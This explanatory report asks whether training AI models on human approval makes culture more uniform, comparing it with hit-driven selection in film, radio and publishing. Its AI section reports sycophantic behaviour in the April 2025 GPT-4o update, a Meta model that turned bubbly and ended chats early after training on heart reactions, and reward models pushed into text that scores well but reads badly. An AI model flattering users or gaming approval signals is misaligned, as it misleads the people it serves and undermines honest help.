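# Does Training Generative AI for Mass Approval Make Culture More Uniform?

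## What is mass approval in AI training, and how can cultural sameness be measured?

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, music or video on request. The best studied are large language models, which write text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them partly on approval. People, or other models standing in for people, choose between answers, and training makes the chosen kind of answer more likely. Long before generative AI, film studios and publishers did something comparable, which this report calls hit-driven selection. They picked which works to make or promote by the size of the audience they expected each to win.

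The worry in both cases is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of a collection of works or answers, regardless of their individual quality. Discussions of it tend to conflate three claims: that a model's outputs are alike, that approval training made them alike, and that culture has become more uniform as a result. The earlier claims can be true without the later ones. A model's outputs might be alike because of the texts it first learned from rather than approval training. And a repetitive model might not affect culture if few people use its text unedited.

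### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Asked for a poem about autumn, it may write one, or it may continue as though the request were the first line of a forum thread. Everything developers do to the model after this is called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company OpenAI post-trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Laboratories have used variations of this method ever since.

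Training for mass approval begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, had them write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained its base model, GPT-3, on those answers.

Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Well over half of those prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so the contractors' taste in stories and ideas influenced the training along with their views on accuracy.

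No team can rank every answer a model might give, so OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will approve of an answer and expresses this as a single score. Reward models of this kind commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that converts wins and losses in paired comparisons into a score for each competitor. A single score doesn't show whether raters disagreed. If half of them prefer a strange poem to a pleasant one and half prefer the reverse, the two poems get the same score.

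Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The assistant-in-training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, an assistant pushed hard enough towards high scores will drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers usually restrain this drift with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the same model as it stood before this stage. (The optimum of such training has an exact formula, which bears on how far the answers concentrate.)

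Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a shortcut that skips the separate reward model. The developer trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, summarises the method as refining the model through a loss function built on the same Bradley–Terry formula. Training with a reward model and direct preference optimisation both count as preference tuning.

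Preference tuning does what its designers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and even preferred an InstructGPT model with a hundredth of the parameters to that GPT-3 model. Ouyang and colleagues specified that these were the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

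### Whose approval counts

Forty contractors are too few to count as a mass, but the word "mass" fits better once a laboratory merges many people's choices into one score, trains one model on it and serves that model to hundreds of millions of people. How well the word fits also depends on the source of approval.

AI companies still use paid raters. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. AI models also do some of the rating. In *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI describes using its strongest reasoning models as reward models to tune the style and personality of its chatbot Grok, which have no verifiably correct answer. xAI still checked for user approval by testing the result on live traffic, where users who saw two answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred the new model's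 answer 64.78% of the time.

Users show approval more directly when they click a thumbs-up or a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta on the heart reactions that people leave on chatbot messages. Hearts are rare, about one per thousand messages, and they cluster in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a model trained with a larger weight on hearts received them at a 28% higher rate. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. This model also scored 16% lower on a separate measure of helpfulness. Because people often leave a heart as they sign off, it began to end conversations too early, and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

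Public voting adds a last source. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one; the votes feed a ranking. By June 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. LMArena tells its visitors that their preferences have already changed how laboratories train models and which ones they release, and although a leaderboard has every reason to say so, there is independent support. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, under a policy that let favoured companies publish only their best score. That is hit-driven selection in a plain form, and it needs no retraining at all. Training on the votes works too. When Singh and colleagues raised the share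 of Arena data in a model's training mix from nothing to 70%, its win rate on a related test went from 23.5% to 49.9%. (Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user approval making a model behave worse is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI began to roll out on 24 April 2025. Within days it was clear that the new version flattered people. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. In its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began a full return to the earlier version the next day.

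OpenAI believes that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, combined with several other changes, weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The company had used such feedback before and found it useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it, and the company launched it based on that result. The live comparison might have caught the fault, but it measured much the same thing as the signal that probably helped cause it.

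The episode is limited evidence about homogenisation. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal from the other changes. It also didn't measure variety, and a flattering model could in principle flatter in many different ways. The episode does show that a change in training can alter an assistant's manner for a vast audience in a weekend. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". Much of the later argument about minority tastes concerns the default answer, meaning what a model says when the prompt names no perspective, style or audience.

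It is harder to establish which signals laboratories use in 2026. Anthropic mentions crowd workers, but it also describes post-training as aimed at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, which is a different target from popularity. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning and does not name raters or user clicks as a source of reward. In its release notes for another 2026 model, GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI wrote that the model "directly reflects user feedback", which could mean that the feedback served as a reward signal or only that engineers worked through a list of complaints. Nobody outside the companies can currently say how much a leading model's training depends on mass approval.

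*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the frequent goblins and gremlins in OpenAI models' metaphors to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Training applied the reward only in the Nerdy setting, yet creature words grew at nearly the same relative rate outside it, and some of the resulting text went into later models' fine-tuning data. The reward was for a playful style, and there is no sign that a crowd had voted for it. Still, the case shows that homogenised output can be odd, not just bland as people often picture it.

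### Four levels of variety

"AI makes everything the same" can refer to at least four different collections:

- the answers one model gives when people put the same request to it many times;
- the answers that different companies' models give to that request;
- the works that different people make with a model's help;
- the culture as a whole, including everything made without AI.

Evidence of sameness or variety at one level does not by itself show the same at the others. If each company's model always gave the same answer, but that answer differed from company to company, each model would be repetitive, yet users of different models would still get different answers. A model that offers a wide range of options also adds little variety to its users' work if they all choose the same one.

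The most important case for this subject is one in which a model's answers get better while its users' works become more similar. Suppose ten writers each need a metaphor for memory. Working alone, they find ten different ones, some good and some weak. Then they ask a model that has learned which metaphors raters like. Eight of them receive "an attic", one "a tide" and one "a theatre", and all ten use the metaphor they receive. If the attic is better than most of what they would have found alone, the average quality goes up. Few of the writers have any reason to complain, and the loss of variety is visible only to someone who reads all ten.

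Raters are in the same position as the writers. A rater sees one prompt and a couple of answers, and judges which is better. The comparison doesn't show how many other people will receive the attic that week, so a reward model trained on such comparisons can't learn the downside of repetition.

Quality and variety have also moved in opposite directions in tests of real models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares stories by versions of the openly released model Olmo 3, which wrote 16 stories for each prompt. The fully post-trained versions beat the base model in more than 97% of head-to-head comparisons, while the variety of their stories fell by about 63%. Another AI model judged the comparisons, so the quality result is itself a kind of machine approval. The figures also cover post-training as a whole, and preference tuning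 is only one part of it.

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) cites research on works by different users. After a model polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays, the texts were more similar in complexity, and it was harder to predict an author's politics, personality, gender or age from the writing. The paper also proposes a loop that would reach the whole culture, in which people absorb patterns from the models' output and write accordingly, and later models train on the result. It is an opinion article, and the loop is its most speculative part.

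### Measuring variety

Most studies start from sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compute the distance between every pair of texts in a collection and take the average. An average of zero means that all the texts have the same meaning.

The effective number is a more intuitive measure: the number of equally common kinds that would give the same spread. For the ten metaphors, split 8/1/1, a simple count gives three kinds, which overstates the variety because two of them appear only once. Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next item is, is 0.64 for this split (in natural logarithms). Raising *e* to that power gives an effective number of about 1.9, compared with exactly 3 for three equally common metaphors.

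Somebody has to decide what counts as a kind before doing that calculation. The Vendi Score, which Karouzos and colleagues use, is calculated from the similarities between embeddings, so it doesn't require that decision, and two near-duplicates count as less than two. The table shows both measures for some invented collections of ten metaphors, with the distance between unrelated metaphors set at 1 and the distance between "an attic" and "a loft" set at 0.1.

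| Ten metaphors for memory | Average distance | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All different and unrelated | 1.00 | 10 |
| Eight attics, a tide, a theatre | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| Eight attics, a loft, a tide | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| All different, each 0.38 from every other | 0.38 | 4.0 |

The second and fourth rows have the same average distance, though one collection is mostly repeats with two outliers and the other is a set of loosely related ideas with no repeats. The effective number distinguishes them. But it would be 1.9 whether the eight copies were attics or tides, so it doesn't show which kinds survived or whose images disappeared. Small samples can also miss rare kinds. A metaphor that a model produces once in a hundred tries will be missing from about 90% of batches of ten.

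Neither measure separates good variety from bad, so ten different wrong answers to a sum count as more varied than ten right ones. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could discard the errors and measure the variety that remained. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the apparent loss of variety was narrowing among correct solutions. Short stories can't be filtered this way because they have no correct answers to check against.

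Embeddings also miss things that readers would notice. On the story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues used a word-level measure as well as an embedding one, and the two moved in opposite directions. For one post-trained version, the stories became more varied in wording (from 0.23 to 0.80) but more alike in meaning, with the average distance between them falling from 0.54 to 0.20. On contested questions of value, a further test still found contradictions among answers whose embeddings had become more similar. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether those were real differences of stance or incoherence. How close two texts must be to count as the same is also disputed, especially in comparisons between companies' models.

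An alternative is to ask people whether two ideas are the same. A person sees at once that the loft and the attic are the same idea, and Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work by Tevet and Berant in which automatic measures lagged behind human judgement. But human judging is slow and expensive, so the collections people judge are small. Judges also disagree about what counts as the same idea, and one who does not know a tradition may mistake its variations for repetition.

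Measuring sameness across a whole culture first requires deciding whether to count what writers publish or what people read. A thousand strange novels with fifty readers each would make published fiction much more varied but barely change the variety of what most people read.

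## Did the pursuit of hits narrow what Hollywood made?

In "Stability in Competition" (1929), the economist Harold Hotelling argued that competition for customers makes sellers more alike. He imagined two shops choosing where to stand on a street. Customers live evenly along it and walk to the nearer shop. A shop near one end can win customers by moving towards its rival, so both shops end up side by side in the middle. The average customer would have a shorter walk if each shop stood a quarter of the way along the street from its own end. Hotelling thought that the same incentive made political parties, churches and brands of cider resemble one another.

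Later economists showed that shops free to set their own prices have a reason to locate apart, because close neighbours undercut each other. Broadcasters and film studios have less of this incentive to differ, since radio listeners pay nothing and a ticket for an unusual film usually costs about as much as a ticket for a sequel.

### One town, three tastes

In 1952, Peter Steiner turned the idea into a model of radio programming. In the model, each listener wants one kind of programme and switches off if no station offers it. Stations that offer the same kind split its listeners equally, and each station tries to attract the largest audience it can.

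Suppose a town has 100 listeners, of whom 80 want pop, 15 want drama and 5 want jazz. The first station plays pop and gets all 80. A second could have the 15 drama listeners to itself, but half the pop audience is 40, so it plays pop too. The third, fourth and fifth stations also choose pop, because even five pop stations get 80/5 = 16 listeners each, more than the 15 who want drama. A sixth would get only 80/6 = 13.3 from pop, so it broadcasts drama. The jazz listeners wait much longer, because each of the first 17 stations can get more than five listeners from pop or drama. The eighteenth would get exactly five from any of the three formats.

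If one owner had all three stations, a second pop station would only take listeners from the first, so the owner would run one station of each kind and reach all 100 people. Three rival owners would all play pop and reach 80. The duplication arises because each rival counts the listeners it gains and ignores the ones it takes from others, not because anyone in the town has bad taste or wants sameness.

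Steiner's result depends on listeners refusing any substitute for their favourite. Beebe (1977), in *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets*, worked out counterexamples. One also arises in the same town if stations can air a light variety show that is nobody's favourite but that all 100 people would accept if their favourite were off the air. The single owner can then close two stations and reach everyone with the variety show. Three rivals would still play pop, with 26.7 listeners each, because a station that switched to the variety show would win only the 20 people who don't like pop. So the monopoly gives everyone a second choice, while competition gives 80 people their first choice and 20 people nothing. Which is better depends on how much people mind getting their second choice.

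*Policy Discourse and Broadcast Practice*, a critique of US broadcasting regulation, describes "least objectionable program" viewing, in which networks aim for second choices that many viewers share rather than first choices on which they differ.

Costs make things worse for small groups. If a station needs ten listeners to break even, the town can support eight pop stations and one drama station, and even a monopolist would not play jazz to five people. The economist Joel Waldfogel calls the underlying effect a "preference externality", meaning that what you can get depends on how many people near you want the same thing. If the town's population doubled, its ten jazz fans could support a station. In US radio, Waldfogel found that Black people listened more in cities with larger Black populations, while a larger white population increased their listening little or not at all. Cheaper stations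 would also help. If a station needed only four listeners to break even, the original town could support 24 stations, including 20 for pop and one for jazz.

### What happened when radio owners merged

Steiner's model implies that mergers should increase variety, and a change in US law made it possible to test this in radio. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 relaxed the limits on how many stations one company could own in a city, more so in large markets than in small ones. Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, used that difference to separate the effect of mergers from other changes in radio. They compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997. Between those years, the average number of owners per market fell from 18.6 to 14.9.

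They did not expect theory to settle the matter. In one of their examples, two rival stations both sit at the middle of a line representing listeners' tastes, as in Hotelling's model. After a merger, the owner moves the stations to the quarter points, and per-station profits rise by more than 80%. In another, the new owner of three stations makes more money by shutting one. In a third, the owner keeps its stations fairly close together to leave no gap for a newcomer.

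The results partly supported Steiner. Markets with 30 or more stations lost about nine owners on average and gained 1.2 stations and 4.2 formats, such as country or classical. Markets with fewer than 15 stations, where ownership hardly changed, gained 3.9 stations but only 2.7 formats. Mergers therefore raised the number of formats relative to the number of stations, and this finding was largely robust when Berry and Waldfogel changed their methods. The effect on the total number of formats was less certain. Their main estimate was that each lost owner added about 0.15 of a format, but the effect was not significant in several alternative calculations.

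The merged companies also did not spread their stations across formats as widely as Steiner's monopolist would. When one company owned two stations in the same market, they had identical formats 5.0% of the time, compared with 8.4% for two stations it owned in different markets. But the same-market pairs were more likely to have similar formats (27.7% against 22.0%). Berry and Waldfogel think that owners ran similar stations to keep competitors out of nearby formats. The trade press called one such cluster, a group of New York stations aimed at women, the "Wall of Women".

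Format labels can also exaggerate variety. Of the 30 songs that rock stations played most, 14 were also in the top 30 for alternative stations. Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, found that companies moved newly acquired music stations away from each other but towards other companies' stations, so variety across the market did not increase. Rivals seem to crowd into popular formats, but common ownership did not reliably serve the listeners they had neglected.

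### The top of the chart and everything below it

A film studio with a yearly slate is a little like the owner of several stations. It avoids releasing two similar films on the same weekend, but it also competes with other studios for the same large audience. We can count both the films distributors release and the films audiences pay to see, and the two counts lead to very different answers.

| US cinema | Earlier | Later |
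|---|---|---|
| Original screenplays, share of films (Follows) | 60.4% (1984) | 62.8% (2023) |
| Original screenplays, share of box office (Follows) | 73% (1984) | 30.6% (2023) |
| Franchise films, share of wide releases (cprfilm) | about a fifth (2000) | about a quarter (2025) |
| Franchise films, share of wide-release takings (cprfilm) | 37% (2000) | 69% (2025) |

Two analyses found that the supply of original films barely changed while money moved away from them, though they define originality differently. The film-data analyst Stephen Follows traced the origins of 58,900 features released in the US between 1974 and 2023, and counted a film as original if its script didn't come from existing material. In *Examining The Franchise Economy*, the newsletter writer cprfilm classified 4,751 films that played in at least 500 US cinemas from 2000 to early 2026, and counted a film as original if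 it didn't belong to a series with more than one wide release.

The change is largest among the biggest hits. The newsletter Experimental History counted the sequels, prequels, remakes, reboots and spin-offs among the 20 top-grossing films of every year since 1977. They made up about a quarter of the list until 2000, more than half in every year from 2010, and nearly all of it by the early 2020s. The author concedes that links between older films are easier to miss, which would exaggerate the rise, but Verdict found a similar rise in the top ten, from an average of two remakes or sequels a year in the 1980s to seven between 2010 and 2024. By TechSpot's count, all of the top ten films of 2024 were sequels or prequels.

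Book and Film Globe's *In 2025, Familiarity Breeds Content* finds that only three of 2025's top 25 films didn't build on a known property: *Sinners*, *Weapons* and *F1*. The year's biggest film, *A Minecraft Movie*, counts as a new film franchise but came from the best-selling video game of all time.

Original films did better in 2026. Screen Daily reported in August that four of the ten biggest films worldwide were US films outside any franchise, compared with one in 2025. They were only loosely original, since *The Odyssey* comes from Homer, *Project Hail Mary* from a bestselling novel and *Michael* from the life of Michael Jackson. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst who called the season a "hybrid summer", in which the horror films *Backrooms* and *Obsession* did well alongside the usual brands. Mondello (2026) reports in *Hollywood's summer box office is glowing* that US cinemas were on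 course for their highest takings in a decade. One good summer doesn't reverse a 40-year trend, and these counts stop before the Christmas releases, but they suggest that audiences could still make an unfamiliar film a hit.

The figures from cprfilm are partly circular, because a film counts as part of a franchise if it later got a sequel, and films get sequels because they were hits. *Finding Nemo*, for example, counts as a franchise film in 2003, although it was an original story. This inflates the franchise share in any given year, but it probably doesn't explain the growth, because older hits have had more time to get sequels than recent ones. Follows's measure doesn't have this problem, and it moves in the same direction.

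A more serious objection is that none of these figures measure what the films are like. Follows points out that *Avatar* is officially an original screenplay, though few viewers would call its story new, and that *The Dark Knight* is a sequel to a reboot of a comic-book adaptation. The franchise label also now covers a wide range. In 2025 cprfilm counted 60 franchise films from 52 series, a record, including Japanese animation and horror as well as superheroes.

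*Quantitative analysis of the evolution of novelty in cinema through crowdsourced keywords* (2013) is an attempt to measure content directly. It scores each film by how rarely its plot keywords, supplied by users of a film database, had appeared in earlier films. A second score does the same for combinations of keywords. By that score, the typical film became more novel in the 1960s, and films differed less in how novel they were. The study also found that revenue rose with novelty up to a point and then fell, so a studio seeking hits would have a reason to be somewhat original but not very. Its yearly series ends in 1998, before most of the growth in franchises.

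The middle of the market clearly shrank. In the early 2000s, 60% of original wide releases in cprfilm's data grossed between $15 million and $90 million. By 2021–25 only 28% did, and 67% grossed less than $15 million. The median original grossed $33 million in 2008–14 and $6 million in 2021–25. The median for franchise films also fell, from $103 million to $70 million, so their growing advantage came mostly from the steep drop in what originals earned. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so the real declines were steeper.

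### Why studios bet on so few films

Studios wanted hits in 1984 too, so the wish for a large audience can't by itself explain why the charts changed. Familiar films must have become a better bet, or the alternatives a worse one.

In *Blockbusters* (2013), Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School argued that an entertainment company does better by spending heavily on a few likely hits than by spreading its money evenly. A large campaign costs less per ticket sold, people like to see what others are seeing, and a very big film can sell abroad and as merchandise. Her cautionary example is the television network NBC, which tried to protect its margins by avoiding expensive bets and lost its audience. Her argument is about what is profitable for one company. If every studio follows it, they may all chase the same viewers on the same weekends, like Steiner's pop stations.

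The studios did release fewer films, going from about 200 in 2006 to under 120 in 2013 by their trade association's count, while other distributors went from roughly 400 to well over 500. In 2007, the last year for which the association published the figure, its members spent an average of about $107 million to make and market each film. With that much at stake, a sequel is attractive because the studio can estimate the size of its audience. DVD sales, which had helped mid-sized films recover their costs, also began to fall in the late 2000s.

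Foreign audiences probably pushed in the same direction. By 2013 about 70% of the world's box office came from outside the US and Canada, and spectacle translates better than dialogue or jokes. Studios also became careful about offending censors. The makers of the 2012 remake of *Red Dawn* digitally changed the invading army from Chinese to North Korean. But a larger market can also support variety, because people with an unusual taste are easier to serve when a distributor can reach them in 50 countries. And foreign viewers don't always want what Hollywood sells. The Chinese animated film *Ne Zha 2* took around $2 billion in 2025, nearly all of it in China.

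Studios also seek approval for each film before they release it. At a test screening, recruited viewers watch an unfinished version and rate it, usually on a five-point scale, and executives look at the percentage who tick the top two boxes. Like a reward model's score, this percentage doesn't show how much viewers disagree. In the original ending of *Fatal Attraction* (1987), the rejected lover kills herself and leaves evidence that incriminates the married man. Test audiences disliked it, so Paramount paid for a new ending in which the man's wife shoots the lover, and the film became one of the year's biggest hits. The evidence that test screenings make films more alike consists mostly of anecdotes like this one. The screenings also happen too late to affect which films a studio decides to make.

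Some critics blame ownership. In an interview with UC San Diego, the media scholar Andrew deWaard attributes a "homogenized, non-diverse media ecosystem" to mergers and other financial tactics. This is the opposite of what Steiner predicted, but it fits Beebe's model and the example of a merged owner closing a station. After Disney bought most of 21st Century Fox in 2019, the combined company released far fewer films in cinemas than the two had separately, although the pandemic and Disney's move into streaming happened at almost the same time.

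Audiences also began going to the cinema less often. The media analyst Matthew Ball, in *The Absurdities of 'Franchise Fatigue' and Sequelitis*, notes that about 27% of Americans went at least once a month in 2002 and that only 10–12% do now, while the share who never go has stayed at about one in four. Someone who sees two films a year will probably choose ones they expect to like, rather than risk an unfamiliar one as someone who sees twenty might. On this account, the range of hits narrowed because people went less often. But regular moviegoers may also have left because studios stopped making the films they liked, though Ball doubts that franchises drove people away. Attendance figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

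### Did studios read their audience correctly?

Studios that pursue hits rely on executives' forecasts, which may be wrong. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) have argued since 2014 that executives are wrong about casting.

*Hollywood Diversity Report 2026 Part 1* (Ramón, Tran and colleagues, 2026), the latest study of cinema releases, groups 109 English-language films of 2025 by the share of the cast who are BIPOC (Black, Indigenous or other people of colour). Films in the 41–50% band had the highest median takings, at $117.1 million worldwide, according to No Film School's *New Hollywood Study Finds a Surprising Box Office 'Sweet Spot'* (2026). Project Casting's *Hollywood's Biggest Films Were Less Diverse in 2025* adds that this band includes the BIPOC share of the US population, 45.2%, and that BIPOC moviegoers bought most of the opening-weekend tickets for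 11 of the year's 20 biggest films. Yet BIPOC actors played only 23.1% of the leads, according to the report as quoted in Fox News' *Hollywood elites are completely out of touch with the American people*. If the casts explain the takings, studios have been missing out on revenue.

They probably don't explain them. Films in the leading band also opened in the most cinemas, 3,460 on average, so distributors had already decided to push them hard. In a separate analysis, Follows found that each band is narrower than one actor's share of the cast. The bands cover ten percentage points each, but the report counts eight actors per film, so one actor is 12.5 points. Recasting two minor roles can move a film up by two bands. The leading band has also changed from year to year. Over 15 years of films, the 21–30% band led six times, the 31–40% band four times and the 41–50% band five times.

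Follows then ran his own tests on 2,600 hit films from 2000 to 2025, comparing films of the same genre, year and type. He combined six measures of a cast, including the effective number of ethnic groups in it, with several statistical models to produce 108 versions of the test. The results ranged from 11% lower takings for more diverse casts to 7% higher. The median was 2% lower, and 86% of the results were within 5% of zero. He found no sign that diverse casts meaningfully raise takings or that audiences punish them. However, the most diverse casts appeared in the films with the lowest budgets, and this finding held up in all his checks.

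If audiences are roughly indifferent to the make-up of a cast, their taste can't justify giving BIPOC actors half their proportionate share of leading roles, or putting diverse casts in lower-budget films. The cause would have to lie earlier, in who pitches films, which films get funded and what executives believe will sell. In TheWrap's *Women Directed Just Over 10% of 2025's Biggest Films* (2026), Ana-Christina Ramón, who co-founded the UCLA series, suggests that such beliefs might last because the media treat a successful film by a director of colour "as surprising or an anomaly".

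Follows's finding is limited because his sample contains only the 100 biggest films of each year, which might exclude films whose casts did put audiences off. He also had to guess the backgrounds of about 16% of the people, though his conclusion held even under extreme assumptions about them. And a film can have a representative cast without adding to the variety of stories Hollywood tells.

### Cheaper films, and more of them

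Waldfogel, the economist who explained why small groups go unserved, also makes the best case against the claim that pursuing hits narrowed what Hollywood made. In *Digital Renaissance* (2018), he argues that digital technology has made culture richer by cutting the cost of making and distributing it. In the example of the town with three tastes, lower costs reduce the break-even audience from ten listeners to four.

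Waldfogel's argument also relies on the industry being bad at predicting success. If, say, one cheap film in a hundred turns out to be remarkable and nobody can tell in advance which, an industry that makes 500 a year gets five remarkable films and one that makes 3,000 gets thirty. When films cost more to make, studios had to choose before filming and would have rejected many of those thirty. He shows that the number of new American films grew several times over between 1990 and 2010, and that independent films took a growing share of critics' praise.

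Sean Baker, for example, shot *Tangerine* (2015), a comedy about two transgender sex workers in Los Angeles, on iPhones for about $100,000. *Backrooms*, one of the hits of summer 2026, grew out of short videos that its director, Kane Parsons, began posting on YouTube as a teenager. Documentaries also rose from 3.5% of US releases in 1984 to 16.8% in 2023, according to Follows's first dataset.

More films need not mean more kinds of film, however. The town with cheap stations gets its jazz, but 20 of its 24 stations play pop. Waldfogel's evidence is also mainly about quantity and quality, and a large supply of good films could still be fairly uniform. Nor does supply guarantee an audience. Experimental History suggests that abundance may even help the franchises, because people who face thousands of options fall back on names they know. The result would be a growing range of films that few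 people see underneath a narrowing list of films that nearly everyone has heard of. (Publishing raises the same question about bestsellers and the books below them.)

Streaming could change this. Unlike a cinema, a subscription service gains little from a second film for people who are already content to pay, but it may gain a subscriber from a film for people nobody else serves. It therefore has some of the incentives of Steiner's single owner. But it can also fill its catalogue with programmes that everyone will tolerate, as in Beebe's model, and each film for a small group still has to justify its cost.

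According to cprfilm, the adult dramas, comedies and thrillers that used to fill the middle of the market have either moved to streaming or stopped getting wide releases. The box-office record can't show which has happened. If most of them moved to streaming, the range of films in cinemas narrowed, but the range people watched may have stayed much the same. Netflix began publishing viewing hours for most of its catalogue only in 2023, too late to compare with the years when those films were still filling cinemas.

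## Did the pursuit of bestsellers narrow what publishers bought?

A novel costs far less to produce than a film, so a publisher can spread its money over many more books than a studio can over films. Penguin Random House, the largest publisher in the United States, publishes more than 2,000 new books a year there. In 2020 it agreed to buy a big rival, Simon & Schuster, and the government sued to stop the deal. At the trial, executives explained under oath how they choose and pay for books. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022), which blocked the merger, reports that only 35 books in 100 make a profit and that the top 4% of those, or between one and two of every 100 books, earn 60% of the profit.

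Sales are lopsided too. Of 45,571 new titles from ten large publishers, about 15% sold fewer than a dozen print copies in a year, two-thirds sold fewer than 1,000, and 0.4% sold 100,000 or more. Kristen McLean, an analyst at the sales tracker BookScan, gave these figures in reply to an exaggerated claim, which spread online after the trial, that half of all new books sell fewer than a dozen copies.

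With odds like these, a publisher could buy a wide range of books, since nobody knows which will sell well, or look for books that resemble the last bestseller. The trial produced evidence of both habits. Markus Dohle, then head of Penguin Random House, compared publishers to "angel investors" who back thousands of ideas and expect a few to succeed. But publishers decide what each idea is worth mainly by looking at how earlier books sold.

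### How a publisher decides what to pay

Publishers usually pay an author an advance, an upfront payment against royalties, which are the author's share of sales. The author keeps the advance even if the royalties never match it. Michael Pietsch, then head of the publisher Hachette, testified that about half of its books earn enough royalties to cover their advances, while the agent Andrew Wylie put the figure at 5% for the books he represents. The advance is therefore often all an author gets, and agents generally sell to the highest bidder.

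To work out a bid, an editor forecasts the book's profit or loss from its expected sales, its price and the costs of production and marketing. Expected sales matter most, and the editor estimates them from "comp titles", or comps, earlier books that resemble the new one in subject, literary merit or the author's background.

Suppose a publisher makes $10 on each copy after printing and shipping, and expects to spend $60,000 on editing, design and marketing. If the comps sold about 20,000 copies each, the forecast leaves $140,000 for the advance and the publisher's profit. If they sold 5,000, the forecast is a $10,000 loss, even before paying the author. Of two equally good manuscripts, one can be forecast to make money and the other to lose it because their agents compared them to different books.

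The court found that editors will "stretch" beyond the forecast for a book they badly want, and that they also consider prizes, growing categories and their relationship with the author. Auctions can push offers higher still. In one, the highest opening bid was $300,000 and the winning bid, seven rounds later, was $1.5 million. Pietsch said that other bidders' interest "validates" a publisher's own sense of what a book is worth. Such bidding wars raise the price only of books that more than one editor wants. AWP's *What the US v. Penguin Random House Ruling Means for Writers*, a summary from an association of writing programmes, reports that the 2% of books with advances of $250,000 or more account for 70% of all the money publishers spend on advances.

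### Why past sales favour familiar books

Laura McGrath, a literary scholar then at Stanford, studied comps (comparable titles) by collecting data on 10,220 new fiction titles from publishers' catalogues for 2013 to 2019 and interviewing editors. *Why Most Fiction Constitutes a Bunch of "Me Too" Books*, by the blogger fwmartin3 (2019), quotes her conclusion: "Above all, comps are conservative."

Comps can favour familiar books even if readers don't. Suppose readers like familiar and strange novels equally well, and one in ten of each kind becomes a hit. If publishers brought out ten familiar novels and one strange one last year, the chance that at least one familiar novel became a hit is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10% for the strange one. So an agent with a new familiar novel can probably point to a recent success, while an agent with a strange one usually can't, although the two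 books have the same prospects. Editors then buy a larger share of familiar novels, which makes next year's comps favour them even more.

An editor who looked up average sales for each kind of book, flops included, would be harder to mislead. But agents pick comparison titles to make a case, and an average based on one recent book is of very little use. A publisher also finds out when it has overpaid for a familiar novel, but because rejection leaves no sales record, it seldom learns that a strange one it turned down would have sold.

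Promotion can then make the forecast come true. The court called publishers' sales estimates reasonably reliable because books with high advances tend to sell well. But the novelist Stephen King testified that when a big publisher "really gets behind a book", it will probably succeed on some level, so the pattern reflects marketing as well as foresight. The reverse happens to books that get little support. *Reading Between the Lines*, a report by the writers' organisation PEN America, argues that comps entrench inequality because publishers under-promoted many earlier books by authors of colour, and the poor sales of those books then count against the next ones.

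The literary scholars Sinykin and So (2024), in *Has the DEI Backlash Come for Publishing?*, interviewed people who had run into this. The agent Soumeya Bendimerad Roberts sold books by authors of colour partly by comparing them to successful books by white authors. Amber Oliver, an editor, had suitable comparable titles for books by writers of colour and still met resistance, sometimes from colleagues who said "There's already a book out there like this". A book by a Black author could therefore be rejected for having a precedent as well as for lacking one. Publishers who only wanted books that resembled past hits wouldn't have rejected a book for having a precedent, so prejudice about audiences must also have played a part.

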